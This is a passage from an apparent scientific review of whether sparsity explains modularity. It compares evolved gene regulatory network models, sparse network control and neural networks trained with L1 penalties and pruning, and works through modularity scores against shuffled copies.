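With the full matrices, both rules produced networks that did the task almost perfectly, but only multiplicative mutation made them sparse. When the goal had no zeros, so that every signal should affect every gene, the matrices that evolved under multiplicative mutation had D² − D zeros between them, where D is the number of signals and also the number of genes. With four signals and four genes, that leaves 20 of the 32 connections. Friedlander and colleagues count a strength as zero if it is below 0.1% of the average entry in the goal.

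They present D² − D as the maximum number of zeros for any such goal in which no gene's desired response is a weighted sum of the others'. This is true of a typical goal, but not of every goal. For example, a four-by-four network can have 16 zeros instead of 12 if the goal consists of 1s and −1s and any two rows agree in exactly half of their entries.

In this model, a goal is modular if separate groups of signals should affect separate groups of genes. Such a goal contains many zeros, and each zero in the goal allows one more zero in the matrices, so modular goals also allow sparser networks. On these goals, multiplicative mutation led to matrices with the same groups as the goal, while additive mutation led to matrices without groups.

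Friedlander and colleagues measured modularity by comparing the D strongest connections in each matrix with the rest, not by calculating Q. Their measure is 1 if all the other connections are zero. It mostly measures sparsity, and even a four-by-four matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution would score about 0.7. The table below gives Q for the sparsest solutions with four signals and four genes, counting every non-zero strength as one connection. It uses solutions in which each signal affects a single transcription factor, one of several arrangements that evolved. The last column gives the average optimised Q after shuffling the connections within each layer.

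| Desired effects | Connections | Optimised Q | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every signal affects every gene | 20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Two signals affect two genes, the other two affect the other two | 12 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Each signal affects one gene | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A network with all 32 connections has an optimised Q of zero, so sparsity raises modularity a little even when the goal has no parts. The increase is no larger than in the shuffled copies, and a Q of 0.15 is too low for a network to count as modular.

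Sparsity also accounts for most of the high scores on the modular goals. With eight connections, two per transcription factor, every shuffled copy consists of four separate chains, so its Q must be 0.75. But sparsity doesn't determine which signals share a module with which genes. Only one in 24 shuffled copies would link each signal to the right gene, and with two groups of two, only one in 90 would separate the groups correctly. The evolved networks match signals to the right genes because the goal requires it. In this model, the task therefore affects both how sparse a working network can be and what goes into each module.

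Modularity can evolve even when the goal is only approximately modular. When Friedlander and colleagues set a goal in which each signal should have an effect of 2 on its own gene and 0.1 on every other gene, the evolved matrices were nearly diagonal, with one strong connection in each row and column.

The strength of selection also matters. Populations often got stuck for a while with non-modular networks that did the task imperfectly. To escape, a network had to strengthen a new connection while weakening an old one, which temporarily made it less modular. Very strict selection prevented this, and very weak selection produced sparse networks that did the task badly. With suitable settings, the time needed to evolve modules grew roughly as D^1.2, where D is the size of the matrices, so doubling D multiplied the time by about 2.3.

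### Connections that cannot cancel

Multiplication also rarely changes a connection's sign, which might explain the modules by itself. In most of the runs Friedlander and colleagues show, all strengths began as small positive numbers. Their multipliers usually had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so negative values were practically impossible. When they compared the two rules, they used a standard deviation of 0.27, at which about one mutation in 9,000 would change the sign.

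If all strengths are positive, routes from a signal to a gene cannot cancel each other. So when the goal requires that a signal not affect a gene, a perfect solution can have no route between them. Every perfect solution to a modular goal is therefore modular, whatever the mutation rule. Additive mutation easily creates negative strengths, so its networks can keep unwanted routes that cancel each other.

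Friedlander and colleagues found that additive mutation can also make networks sparse if connection strengths can't fall below zero, but they treat this as a special case. They say their own mechanism works whatever the signs of the strengths. This is plausible, but the examples they cite come from the two-number problem. They mention runs of the full model that began with strengths of both signs, but don't report those results separately.

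The sparsity they found on goals without zeros is harder to explain this way. If all the desired effects are positive, a network can achieve them with every connection present and positive, so the lack of negative strengths does not force any connection to disappear. The evidence that multiplicative mutation makes networks sparse is therefore stronger than the evidence that this sparsity makes them modular.

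### Does real mutation work like this?

The biological argument for multiplication starts from how molecules bind. A mutation may add or remove a chemical bond between a protein and DNA, which changes the binding energy by roughly a fixed amount. Binding strength depends exponentially on energy, so adding to the energy multiplies the strength. If one mutation halves the strength and another cuts it to a third, both together cut it to about a sixth. Friedlander and colleagues cite evidence that mutations combine in roughly this way in enzymes and in the binding of proteins to DNA and to each other. They also cite experiments in which mutations weakened interactions more often than they strengthened them.

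This rule cannot create a connection where none exists, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. Real genomes can gain connections when a mutation produces a new site where a transcription factor binds. *Evolution of Gene Regulatory Networks by Fluctuating Selection and Intrinsic Constraints* includes this process and makes new sites more likely when a gene has a longer control region.

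Even so, losing a connection is probably easier than gaining one. Suppose a transcription factor binds only to one exact sequence of ten DNA letters. Each letter can change in three ways, and all 30 changes destroy the site. If a sequence matches nine of the ten letters, only one of its 30 possible changes creates a site, and most sequences match far fewer. Real sites tolerate some mismatches, so the actual difference is smaller. Espinosa-Soto thinks this imbalance is enough to explain, without a wiring cost, why gene regulatory networks are sparse.

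A bias towards losing connections did not produce modules in Tosh's simulations or on the retina task, where the networks of Clune and colleagues did not even become sparser. Espinosa-Soto likewise found that a lower tendency to gain connections did not raise normalised modularity when selection favoured a single pattern of gene activity.

Gradual weakening made networks sparse, but a bias towards deletion did not on the retina task. One possible reason is that a deletion does all its damage at once. If x and y are both 0.5 and have to add up to 1, deleting x lowers fitness by 0.25, but reducing it by 10% lowers fitness by only 0.0025. The network can then recover through a small increase in y before x shrinks again. Connections in the retina networks had whole-number strengths, so they could not shrink gradually like this. But the tasks and networks also differ in many other ways.

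Multiplicative mutation isn't necessary for modules either. Clune and colleagues report that their main results were similar when connection strengths were real numbers and mutation added random amounts to them. So with a wiring cost, networks can become modular even under the kind of mutation that Friedlander and colleagues found didn't produce modules by itself.

### Modules that are cheapest but hard to find

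Mutation can also prevent modules from evolving when a cost favours them. Constantino, Tang and Daoutidis (2019), in *Topology Effects on Sparse Control of Complex Networks with Laplacian Dynamics*, studied networks in which a disturbance at one node spreads to its neighbours. A controller measures the nodes and pushes them back towards their normal state. To do this, it uses feedback channels, each of which lets the state of one node affect the correction at another. The total cost of a network is

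performance cost + γ × number of feedback channels

where the performance cost covers both the effect of disturbances and the effort of correcting them, and γ is the price of a channel. Constantino and colleagues calculated the cheapest controller for three networks with 100 nodes and 300 connections each, one random, one modular and one star-like:

| Price of a channel (γ) | Network with the lowest total cost | Its Q |
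|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Random | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | Modular | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | Star-like | 0.19 |

When channels are cheap, the random network does best because disturbances spread quickly and many nodes can help correct them. At the intermediate price, the modular network saves money by keeping most channels inside its modules. When channels are very expensive, even the modular network needs too many, and a network in which a few hubs inform the other nodes is cheaper.

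All three networks have the same density, so their own sparsity can't explain why the modular one does best at the intermediate price. Its advantage comes from the sparse controller that modules make possible. That advantage disappears when the price of channels is high enough, so stronger pressure for sparsity does not always favour modules.

In *Evolution of Modular Networks through Optimal Sparse Control* (2019), a conference talk published as an abstract, networks evolved with this total cost as their fitness. Random mutation did not produce modular networks, even though modular networks had the lowest cost. Modularity rose when up to 80% of mutations were random and the rest were chosen to help information spread through the network. According to a separate summary of the work, modules also emerged when the starting population was biased. Neither text gives modularity scores or population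 sizes.

One possible reason for the failure is that partly formed modules save few channels. On the retina task, removing any unnecessary connection immediately lowers the wiring cost, so a population can improve one connection at a time. In the control problem, a network may need many changes before its groups are separate enough for a controller with fewer channels.

It's also unclear how much selection contributed when modules did appear. Constantino and colleagues created modular networks without selection by repeatedly rewiring random ones, with 90% of the changes guided by how signals spread through the network and 10% random. If the guided mutations in the talk worked similarly, they could have produced modules by themselves. Repeating the experiment with the same mutations but randomly chosen parents would show whether the control cost made any difference.

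## Gene regulatory networks: modularity beyond what sparsity predicts

Almost every cell in an animal carries the same genes, but a muscle cell and a nerve cell have different ones switched on. The genes in a regulatory network switch one another on and off until the network settles into a combination of active and inactive genes, called a gene activity pattern. The same network can settle into different patterns from different starting states. Signals in different parts of an embryo provide those starting states, so one set of genes can produce many kinds of cell.

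Espinosa-Soto used these networks in 2018 to ask what sparsity contributes to modularity. Sparsity might be sufficient, in which case gene networks would be only as modular as random networks with equally few connections. It might be necessary, in which case dense networks could not evolve modules. Or it might amplify the effect of another cause that can produce modules on its own.

### Twelve networks from plants and animals

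To test whether sparsity is enough to explain modularity, Espinosa-Soto took 12 networks from published models of development. Each model is based on experimental evidence and reproduces a real developmental decision, such as which organ a part of a flower becomes. The average number of connections per node ranges from 1.6 to 3.2 across the networks. Espinosa-Soto compared the optimised Q of each network with that of 1,000 shuffled copies.

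| Network | Nodes | Connections | Q | Mean Q of copies | Normalised modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea urchin embryo | 79 | 209 | 0.531 | 0.358 | 11.26 |
| Macrophage activation | 94 | 170 | 0.590 | 0.482 | 6.45 |
| Thale cress root stem cells | 11 | 34 | 0.384 | 0.205 | 4.59 |
| Thale cress flower organs | 15 | 43 | 0.318 | 0.223 | 2.90 |
| Nematode vulva | 14 | 38 | 0.370 | 0.262 | 2.54 |
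| Mammalian sex determination | 18 | 40 | 0.372 | 0.292 | 2.25 |
| Mouse neural tube | 17 | 33 | 0.403 | 0.339 | 1.64 |
| Pancreas | 5 | 13 | 0.260 | 0.154 | 1.63 |
| Fruit fly mesoderm | 48 | 78 | 0.498 | 0.462 | 1.53 |
| Thale cress vascular bundles | 22 | 35 | 0.491 | 0.431 | 1.48 |
| Lymphoid and myeloid blood cells | 21 | 68 | 0.244 | 0.218 | 1.10 |
| B cells | 22 | 39 | 0.381 | 0.366 | 0.39 |

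In the network for thale cress root stem cells, for example, Q is 0.384. The copies average 0.205 with a standard deviation of 0.039, so the normalised modularity is (0.384 − 0.205)/0.039, or about 4.59.

All 12 networks score above their copies. If each were equally likely to score above or below, this would happen once in 4,096 samples. The calculation assumes that the networks are independent, which may not be quite true because three of them come from the same plant species. Half of the networks score less than two standard deviations above their copies, so the evidence comes mostly from the sample as a whole.

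The normalised scores are a poor guide to which network is most modular. The root network's Q exceeds that of its shuffled copies by 0.179, and the sea urchin network's by 0.173. Yet the sea urchin network's normalised score is more than twice as high, because the network is much larger and the Q of its shuffled copies varies less.

The raw scores are better for judging how much sparsity explains. The 12 networks have an average Q of 0.40, and their copies average 0.32. Sparsity therefore explains most, but not all, of the networks' modularity. Their density and the way their connections are spread over the nodes are together enough to produce almost 80% of it, ranging from 53% for the root network to 96% for the B cell network.

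The modularity that sparsity doesn't explain could have several causes. Espinosa-Soto suggests selection for multiple gene activity patterns, since all 12 networks can produce more than one. But without single-pattern networks to compare them with, we can't tell whether producing several patterns is linked to higher modularity. The way scientists build the models might also contribute. A model that combines two processes studied by different laboratories may lack connections between them because nobody has looked for any.

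In the flower network, at least, the modules make biological sense. The algorithm finds three. One contains genes that determine whether a growing tip produces a flower, another is involved in the choice between reproductive organs and the petals and sepals around them, and the third distinguishes petals and stamens from sepals and carpels.

### Genes that switch and genes that do not

Espinosa-Soto and Wagner proposed in 2010 that multiple patterns produce modules. A network that already produces one pattern may come under selection to produce a second as well, perhaps because a new cell type is evolving. Some genes have the same state in both patterns, and the others have to switch.

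In their model, an active gene counts as 1 and an inactive one as −1. Each connection passes on the state of one gene to another, either unchanged (activation) or with the opposite sign (repression). A gene adds up the signals it receives and becomes active if the sum is positive. Let a be the part of this sum that comes from steady genes, and b the part that comes from switching genes. In the first pattern the sum is

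a + b

In the second pattern every switching gene has the opposite state, so the sum is

a − b

A steady gene needs both sums to have the same sign, so a must be larger than b in absolute value, while a switching gene needs them to have opposite signs, so b must be larger. Each gene must therefore receive more influence from its own group than from the other, leaving aside sums of exactly zero.

Connections between the groups are still possible, but they leave less room for error. Suppose a gene has three connections from its own group, all pushing it towards the correct state, and one from the other group. The push towards the correct state is 3 + 1 = 4 in one pattern and 3 − 1 = 2 in the other. If a disturbance flips one of the three regulators in its own group, the push falls to 2 in the first pattern and to 0 in the second, which is not enough to ensure the correct state. Without the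 connection from the other group, the push would be 3 in both patterns and would fall only to 1.

Selection for reliable patterns should therefore remove connections between the groups. Unlike a wiring cost, which penalises every connection, this mechanism penalises particular ones. It also predicts which genes will end up in the same module.

Espinosa-Soto and Wagner tested it with 200 populations of 100 ten-gene networks. They selected for one pattern for 500 generations, then for two patterns for another 1,500. The two patterns differed in five of the ten genes. To score a network, they started it 500 times from each target pattern, with each gene having a 15% chance of being flipped, and measured how close it came to the target.

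After Espinosa-Soto and Wagner added the second pattern to the target, modularity increased in most populations and stayed high for at least 10,000 generations. In one population, the best network's Q rose from 0.18 to 0.39. Genes that behaved alike increasingly shared a module. When they added a third pattern that split the genes into smaller groups, both the number of modules and modularity rose.

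Modularity did not increase in populations that continued to evolve for one pattern, or in populations without selection. It also stayed the same when all ten genes had to switch. This last control is weaker than it may seem, because changing the sign of every gene also changes the sign of every sum. A network that can maintain the first pattern can therefore nearly always maintain the second, so selecting for both adds little to selecting for one.

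The mutation rule kept all these networks sparse. A gene with two regulators was equally likely to gain or lose one, and a gene with more than two was more likely to lose one. The controls show that this bias does not raise modularity by itself, but the experiment does not establish whether the modules could have evolved without it.

### Evolving modules in dense networks

Espinosa-Soto repeated the experiment in 2018 with a similar model and larger populations. The study evolved 500 populations of 200 networks each, first for 2,000 generations under selection for one pattern, then for 8,000 under selection for two. Because the theory predicts which genes belong to each module, Espinosa-Soto measured modularity with fixed-partition Q, with the steady genes in one group and the switching genes in the other, and normalised it against shuffled copies.

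In the 475 populations that adapted successfully, normalised modularity rose from −0.14 to 2.57 on average. These networks had about 30 of the 100 possible connections, and half of the possible connections lie inside the two groups, so by chance about 15 of the 30 would be inside. A score of 2.57 corresponds to about 21 connections inside the groups.

Espinosa-Soto then varied the density by changing how readily mutation adds connections. Adapting was harder for dense networks. Only 293 of 500 populations succeeded at the highest density, where networks had 70 connections on average, compared with 485 at the lowest density of about 20 connections. Among the populations that succeeded at the highest density, normalised modularity still rose from 0.07 to 1.29.

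These networks did not become modular by losing connections. They ended with an average of 70.6 connections, almost exactly the number that mutation alone would produce. In another set of runs, mutation was equally likely to add or remove a connection, regardless of how many the gene already had. After selection for the second pattern began in these runs, the average number of connections rose from 56 to 60 and normalised modularity rose from −0.08 to 1.88.

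Sparsity is therefore not necessary for networks to become more modular than chance predicts, but the effect in dense networks is small. With 70 connections, a score of 1.29 corresponds to about 38 connections inside the groups, compared with 35 expected by chance. A difference of three connections is easily statistically significant over 293 populations, but 32 connections still run between the groups, so few people would describe such a network as having two modules.

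A network that dense can't be strongly modular around these two groups. Only 50 of the possible connections lie inside the groups, so at least 20 of the 70 must run between them, and Q for this division can't exceed about 0.21. So if being modular means having clearly separate parts, a modular network must be at least somewhat sparse.

### Sparsity as an amplifier

To test whether sparsity amplifies the effect of selection, Espinosa-Soto evolved 500 populations for 20,000 generations, selecting for both patterns throughout. The mutation rule favoured about 40 connections for the first 10,000 generations and about 20 for the rest. Normalised modularity rose from 2.17 at the halfway point to 2.89 at the end. The extra 10,000 generations probably don't explain this increase, because modularity had practically stopped changing by the end of comparable runs.

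If the networks had the number of connections that the mutation rule favours, they lost roughly 70% of the connections between groups (from about 15 to 4) but only about 40% of those inside groups (from about 25 to 16). Mutation reduced the number of connections, and selection influenced which ones remained.

With only one target pattern, the same change in density did not have this effect. Espinosa-Soto used optimised Q here because there is no obvious way to divide the network into modules based on a single pattern. Normalised modularity was −0.44 in the denser networks and −0.63 in the sparser ones, so both were slightly less modular than their shuffled copies. Sparsity raised modularity further above chance only when some connections were more harmful than others.

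Espinosa-Soto suggests two reasons for the amplification. One is that dense networks have more connections between groups, which makes it harder for selection to remove them all. The other is that dense networks have more connections inside groups, which compensate for the harm done by those between groups. In the earlier example, a gene had three connections from its own group and one from the other. If it had five from its own group, the push towards the correct state would be 6 in one pattern and 4 in the other. One flipped regulator would reduce these to 4 and 2, so the gene would still reach the correct state in both patterns. Selection against the connection from the other group would therefore be weaker.

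Randomly flipping genes' starting states also amplifies modularity. Espinosa-Soto compared populations in which each gene's starting state had a 0%, 2.5% or 5% chance of being flipped. Modularity increased in all three, and increased more when flips were more common, although the networks all had about 30 connections. When the chance of a flip rose from 1% to 5% halfway through a run, normalised modularity rose from 2.01 to 2.64, nearly as large an increase as from halving the number of connections.

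This fits the idea that connections between groups are harmful because they make patterns less reliable. Without disturbances, a gene can tolerate such a connection as long as its own group influences it more. But the connection reduces the margin for error, which matters when disturbances are frequent. *On the effects of the modularity of gene regulatory networks* (2021) also found that modularity and robustness go together in networks that perform several functions, and that selection for either one affects the other.

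The amplifying effect of sparsity is probably larger than it appears from the normalised scores. Networks with 30 connections scored 2.57 and those with 70 scored 1.29, a ratio of about two. But the same normalised score corresponds to a smaller difference in Q when a network is dense. In terms of Q, the two scores are about 0.20 and 0.04 above chance, a ratio of nearly five. Density itself causes part of this gap, because dense networks have less room for connections inside the groups.

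### The effect that normalising removes

Espinosa-Soto concludes that sparsity is neither sufficient nor necessary to explain modularity in gene regulatory networks. This objection to the modularity–sparsity hypothesis is weaker than it sounds, because the hypothesis is about raw Q. Normalising removes the effect of density on Q, so sparsity alone could never raise the normalised score.

In the runs with one target pattern, the evolved networks scored slightly below their copies at both densities. Random ten-gene networks with 20 connections have an average optimised Q of 0.28, and scaling by Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula gives about 0.17 for 40 connections. That puts the evolved networks' raw Q at roughly 0.16 with 40 connections, before the change in mutation, and 0.24 with 20 connections after it, an increase of about half. The normalised scores show no benefit from sparsity, but the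 raw scores probably rose much as the hypothesis predicts.

Sparsity is therefore a large part of why gene networks have few connections between their parts, but it doesn't explain which genes make up each part. The runs with two patterns are strong evidence that the task affects this grouping, as the left–right modules were on the retina task.

The experiments also don't test whether a connection cost makes networks sparse, which is the other half of the hypothesis. Espinosa-Soto controlled density through mutation. This separates the effect of density from any other effect of a cost, but it cannot show what a cost would do. A cost might amplify modularity in much the same way, since in both cases selection for the patterns influences which connections survive. It might also do more, because connections that contribute little to either pattern are nearly neutral under Espinosa-Soto's scheme,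 while a cost would penalise them in every generation.

Comparing equally sparse populations, some sparse because of a wiring cost and others because of mutation, would answer this. It would also help to know which of the two keeps real gene networks sparse. Espinosa-Soto credits mutation, but the review *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) describes biological networks as evolving to minimise unnecessary connections, which is closer to a cost.

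The two explanations can both be right. Selection against interference doesn't easily explain why a connection cost raised modularity even on the retina task without separable halves. The rise was larger on the task with separable halves, as one would expect if sparsity amplifies the effect of the task. Espinosa-Soto counts the retina experiment as another case in which selection for several functions produces modules.

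### Repeating the 2010 experiment

Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018), in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, rebuilt the model of Espinosa-Soto and Wagner and initially got the opposite result: modularity fell when they added the second pattern. Their program copied the ten best networks unchanged into each new generation and used a stricter method to choose parents. When they stopped the copying and returned to the original method of choosing parents, modularity rose.

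Even then, the networks with the best scores were often not very modular. Qin and colleagues took the least modular of the top-scoring networks from each of 40 runs and deleted every connection between the two groups. This improved the score in 24 cases. Evolution had apparently not reached better and more modular networks that were only a few deletions away, even though the mutation rule favoured deletions at that density.

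Most of these improvements turned out to be illusory. In a later paper, *Resolving Anomalies in the Behaviour of a Modularity Inducing Problem Domain* (2021), Qin, Gedeon and McKay replaced the random sample of starting states with all 1,024 possible ones, each weighted by its probability, so that a network gets the same score every time. They evolved 100 networks with this exact score and again deleted the connections between the groups. Only seven networks improved and many got worse, whereas the sampled score made it look as if 36 had improved.

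So the connections that remain between groups after a long period of selection are often useful, or at least other parts of the network have come to depend on them. Most such connections may still be harmful when selection for the second pattern begins, but selection against them doesn't push the network steadily towards complete separation.

Modules evolved equally well with the exact score, which rules out random scoring as their cause. The starting states were still disturbed, so the result is compatible with Espinosa-Soto's finding that disturbances promote modularity. Qin and colleagues also noticed that the less modular solutions tended to have more connections among the switching genes. They suspect that these extra connections counteract the influence of the other group. This is the second of Espinosa-Soto's reasons for thinking that density weakens selection for modules.

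In another experiment, Qin and colleagues began with networks that performed perfectly and had no connections between the groups. Selection for both patterns kept modularity fairly high and reduced the number of connections to 17.8, compared with 23.4 in populations without selection. Nearly all the lost connections must have come from inside the modules. Selection for reliable patterns can therefore make networks sparser without any connection cost, at least once they are modular, so a correlation between sparsity and modularity would not mean that sparsity came first. Espinosa-Soto's networks did not lose connections in this way, possibly because, unlike Qin and colleagues' networks, they did not recombine with one another.

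It is uncertain whether the mechanism works in larger networks. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner report a clear rise in modularity in networks of 20 genes, based on 100 populations. Qin and colleagues say that methods which sample the starting states seem unable to produce modules in networks of 20 or more genes, even though they can construct highly fit modular networks of that size by hand. They attribute this to random variation in the fitness scores, which can hide small improvements. The two groups used different mutation rates and ways of choosing parents, and no published comparison of their programs resolves the disagreement. The largest real network in Espinosa-Soto's sample has 94 nodes, so the answer affects how far the simulations can explain that sample.

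Qin and colleagues nevertheless prefer this explanation to a connection cost for biological networks. A cost that is too strong produces tiny networks that don't work, and one that is too weak has no effect. The retina experiment avoided having to tune the strength of the cost by ranking whole populations on both performance and connection cost, which has no obvious counterpart in natural selection. This is a fair criticism of the algorithm, but it doesn't show that real wiring costs fall outside the useful range. The biased mutation in the gene network model has some advantage because it works over a wide range of settings.

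### Several functions without separate modules

A network can also perform several functions without separate modules. Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues (2017), in *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits*, tested all 1,200 ways to wire a certain kind of two-gene circuit, each with ten million sets of connection strengths and other parameters. They placed each circuit in a row of 33 cells and looked for two behaviours. In one, an active state spreads from cell to cell. In the other, each cell suppresses its neighbours, so active and inactive cells alternate.

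Some circuits could produce both behaviours, depending on an outside signal. Jiménez and colleagues found that some of these circuits combine two simpler ones, one for each behaviour, while others cannot be separated this way. The inseparable circuits were just as robust as the combined ones. Robustness is the advantage that modules are supposed to bring in Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's model, so this finding limits how general their mechanism can be.

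However, a two-gene network is too small to contain separate groups with internal connections, and Jiménez and colleagues deliberately looked for circuits in which both functions need both genes. They also surveyed possible circuits instead of evolving them. Their results show that overlapping functions can work well, but not that evolution would favor overlap in a network with enough genes to separate the functions.

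In the fruit fly, gap genes help divide the early embryo into segments. Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, studied four of these genes with a model fitted to measurements of gene activity. The network is small and so densely connected that it has no clusters. Yet in each of three regions along the embryo, the model reproduced the correct activity with only three of the four genes, and a different gene could be left out in each region.

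The three smaller circuits behave differently even though they are wired the same way. Towards the front of the embryo, the boundaries between areas of gene activity stay in place, while further back they move forward. Verd and colleagues argue that the circuits also differ in how sensitive they are to changes in connection strength, so a mutation can alter one behaviour and leave another almost unchanged, which is much of what biologists expect from modules.

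The gap gene network was not among Espinosa-Soto's 12, and it shows that a sample of structurally modular networks may not be representative of development. It divides labour among three circuits, any two of which share two of their three genes. Q cannot detect this division at any density because it assigns each gene to a single group.

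## Neural networks trained by gradient descent under sparsity penalties

Most artificial neural networks learn by gradient descent instead of evolving. The training program calculates how a slight increase in each weight (the strength of a connection) would change the error on the task. It then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats both steps thousands of times.

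The statistical claim should carry over, because Q depends on a network's wiring and not on how the network acquired it. The search claim might not, because networks usually start training with every possible connection, and gradient descent can weaken one connection while strengthening others to compensate. An evolving population depends on mutations that happen to do this.

### How a penalty removes connections

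The usual way to make a network sparse during training is an L1 penalty, a charge on the total size of the weights. The program then minimises

error + λ × Σ |w|

where the sum runs over all weights w, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The charge rises equally steeply for large and small weights, so it pushes every weight towards zero with the same force. A weight stays above zero only if shrinking it would raise the error by more than the penalty saves. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead. Its push fades as a weight shrinks, so weights become small but rarely reach zero.

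Suppose two weights, x and y, must satisfy 2x + y = 2. Using x alone (x = 1, y = 0) gives a penalty of 1 under either L1 or L2. Using both weights (x = 0.8, y = 0.4) gives a penalty of 1.2 under L1 but 0.8 under L2. Minimizing the L1 penalty therefore removes the less effective connection, while minimizing the L2 penalty keeps both.

An L1 penalty differs from a penalty on the number of connections. If two weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, the L1 penalty is 1 whether the network uses one connection or two. An L0.5 penalty, which adds up the square roots of the weights' sizes, is lower for a single connection. It is 1 for one weight of 1, and 1.41 for two weights of 0.5.

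Pruning removes connections by setting the smallest weights to zero. Training then continues on the remaining weights, and the two steps often repeat for many rounds until the network reaches a chosen density.

### Five calculations in one network

In their 2026 experiments, Shi and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, its form and the set of tasks. Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 units. It simultaneously learned five calculations on a pair of binary inputs: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each calculation had its own outputs, but nothing divided the hidden layers into parts.

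After training, the researchers silenced weights one at a time and recorded how much each calculation's output changed. They used these changes to compute a score, M, which is high when each important weight matters for only one calculation. M measures functional specialisation, not wiring. In the deepest hidden layer, the median M was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 with an L1 penalty of strength 1, and 0.88 at strength 5. Doubling the strength to 10 made little difference. The first layer remained much less specialised, probably because all five calculations can use the same early processing of the inputs.

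The L1 penalty also let networks do a calculation with fewer weights. Without a penalty, the weights that mattered most for a calculation, about a quarter of the total, could not fully reproduce it alone. At strength 5, a much smaller set did nearly as well as the whole network. An L0.5 penalty had similar effects, while L2 left larger sets of weights that worked less well and were less specialised. This suggests that removing connections matters more than shrinking them, although L1 and L2 penalties of strength 5 don't necessarily exert the same overall pressure.

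However, sparsity could raise M without organising the network into modules. If a unit in the last hidden layer has only one output connection left, it can affect only one calculation, so every weight leading into it counts as specialised, whatever the unit computes. A network with equally sparse but random wiring might also score high in this layer. Comparing M with its value in shuffled copies of the network would show how much of the increase comes from sparsity alone.

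The subnetworks were useful, which random wiring would not explain. Shi and colleagues fed the output of the a + b subnetwork into the multiplication subnetwork, along with the original a. Together they computed a(a + b) without further training, and at penalty strengths of 5 and 10 they were at least as accurate as the full network. The recombination also worked without a penalty, but with larger subnetworks, so the penalty seems to have concentrated functions that were already partly separable.

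Shi and colleagues found similar specialisation when the five calculations were logical operations and when the inputs were images of handwritten digits. A small transformer, the type of network that most language models use, also developed specialised subnetworks. All these networks had to learn several tasks, so the experiments cannot show what the same penalty does when a task has no separate parts.

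Changing the emphasis among the tasks did make a difference at a fixed penalty. When the error on ab or a(a + b) counted five times as much as the others, each subnetwork's accuracy on its own calculation exceeded its accuracy on the others by 0.16 to 0.19, as a share of the full network's accuracy. When a² or b² counted five times as much, the margin was much smaller. (Even the larger margins are modest, but guessing gets about half of all binary digits right, so the margin could hardly exceed 0.5.)

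### Varying the wiring and the environment separately

Béna and Goodman (2025) varied sparsity and task structure independently, though they built the modules in instead of letting them emerge. Each network again had two densely connected halves and had to recognise two digits. If p is the share of possible connections between the halves that are present, the fixed-partition Q for the two halves is

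Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

As in their earlier study, specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4. With 25 neurons in each half, a Q of 0.4 means that about 69 connections run in each direction between the halves, compared with about six at a Q of 0.49. Sixty-nine is far more than the halves need to exchange one bit.

These networks are not sparse overall, because even with no connections between the halves they would have half of all possible connections. The experiment therefore tests whether separate wiring produces separate functions. It does not test whether overall sparsity produces separate wiring.

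Béna and Goodman changed the task's structure by varying how often the two digits were the same. When they usually were, recognising one usually revealed the other, and the halves did not specialise. Specialisation was stronger when the two inputs were letters from different sets, so that learning to read one helped little with the other. Shi and colleagues reach a related conclusion from a mathematical analysis of a simplified linear model. An L1 penalty in this model separates the weights for different tasks less reliably when the features those tasks depend on are strongly correlated.

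Specialisation depended mainly on how many connections ran between the halves when each half received only its own digit, but mainly on how many neurons each half had when both halves received both digits. In the second case, the halves began to specialise when neither had enough neurons to recognise both digits. A shortage of neurons can therefore cause specialisation in a way that the modularity–sparsity hypothesis doesn't cover.

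Specialisation also changed from one moment to the next. When many connections joined the halves, specialisation dropped as soon as the halves began to exchange signals. In another version, the digits appeared at random times. While only one digit was visible, both halves began to specialise in it. Q stayed the same because the wiring did not change.

### Shuffling weights within layers

Unlike these two studies, the older *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) compared networks that became sparse during training with randomised networks of equal density. For each trained network, it used 50 copies with the weights shuffled within every layer.

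A copy has the same weights in each layer as the original, including the zeros, but arranged differently. Its density and its mix of strong and weak connections are therefore the same. Unlike the copies used for gene networks, these copies do not preserve how many connections each node has, so a difference between a network and its copies could come from hubs as well as from modules.

Filan and colleagues measured modularity with a score called n-cut instead of Q. For each group of neurons, they divided the total weight of the connections leaving the group by the total weight attached to its neurons, then added up the results. A lower n-cut means more separate groups. They used 12 groups, and if each has the same total weight attached to it, the two scores are related by

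Q = 1 − (n-cut + 1)/12

The table gives a rough Q, calculated with this formula, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 90% of their connections pruned.

| Training | n-cut | n-cut of copies | Rough Q | Rough Q of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, not pruned | 10.02 | 10.17 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Handwritten digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Random images, not learned, pruned | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
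| Random images, memorised, pruned | 8.75 | 9.15 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Handwritten digits, L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten digits, modular start, pruned | 5.75 | 9.20 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

On the handwritten digits, pruning lowered the n-cut by 1.14 in the trained networks and by 0.98 in their copies, so sparsity and the mix of weights can account for about 86% of pruning's effect. The rest is small but consistent, since all five pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their copies. All five unpruned networks also had a lower n-cut than all of their copies.

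When networks were trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, the copies accounted for a smaller share of pruning's effect, 65% on digits and 58% on pictures of clothing. Dropout does not target connections, but it increased the margin by which the networks were more modular than their copies.

Some of the extra modularity comes from which connections survive pruning, and some from how strong they are. Filan and colleagues made a second set of copies by shuffling only the non-zero weights, which keeps every surviving connection in place. These copies were more modular than the fully shuffled ones but less so than the trained networks.

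### Learning random labels

Filan and colleagues tested the statistical claim almost in isolation by training networks on 60,000 images of random pixels, each with a random label from 0 to 9. The networks did no better than guessing. Before pruning, they were no more modular than untrained networks. Pruning made them more modular, but only as modular as their copies.

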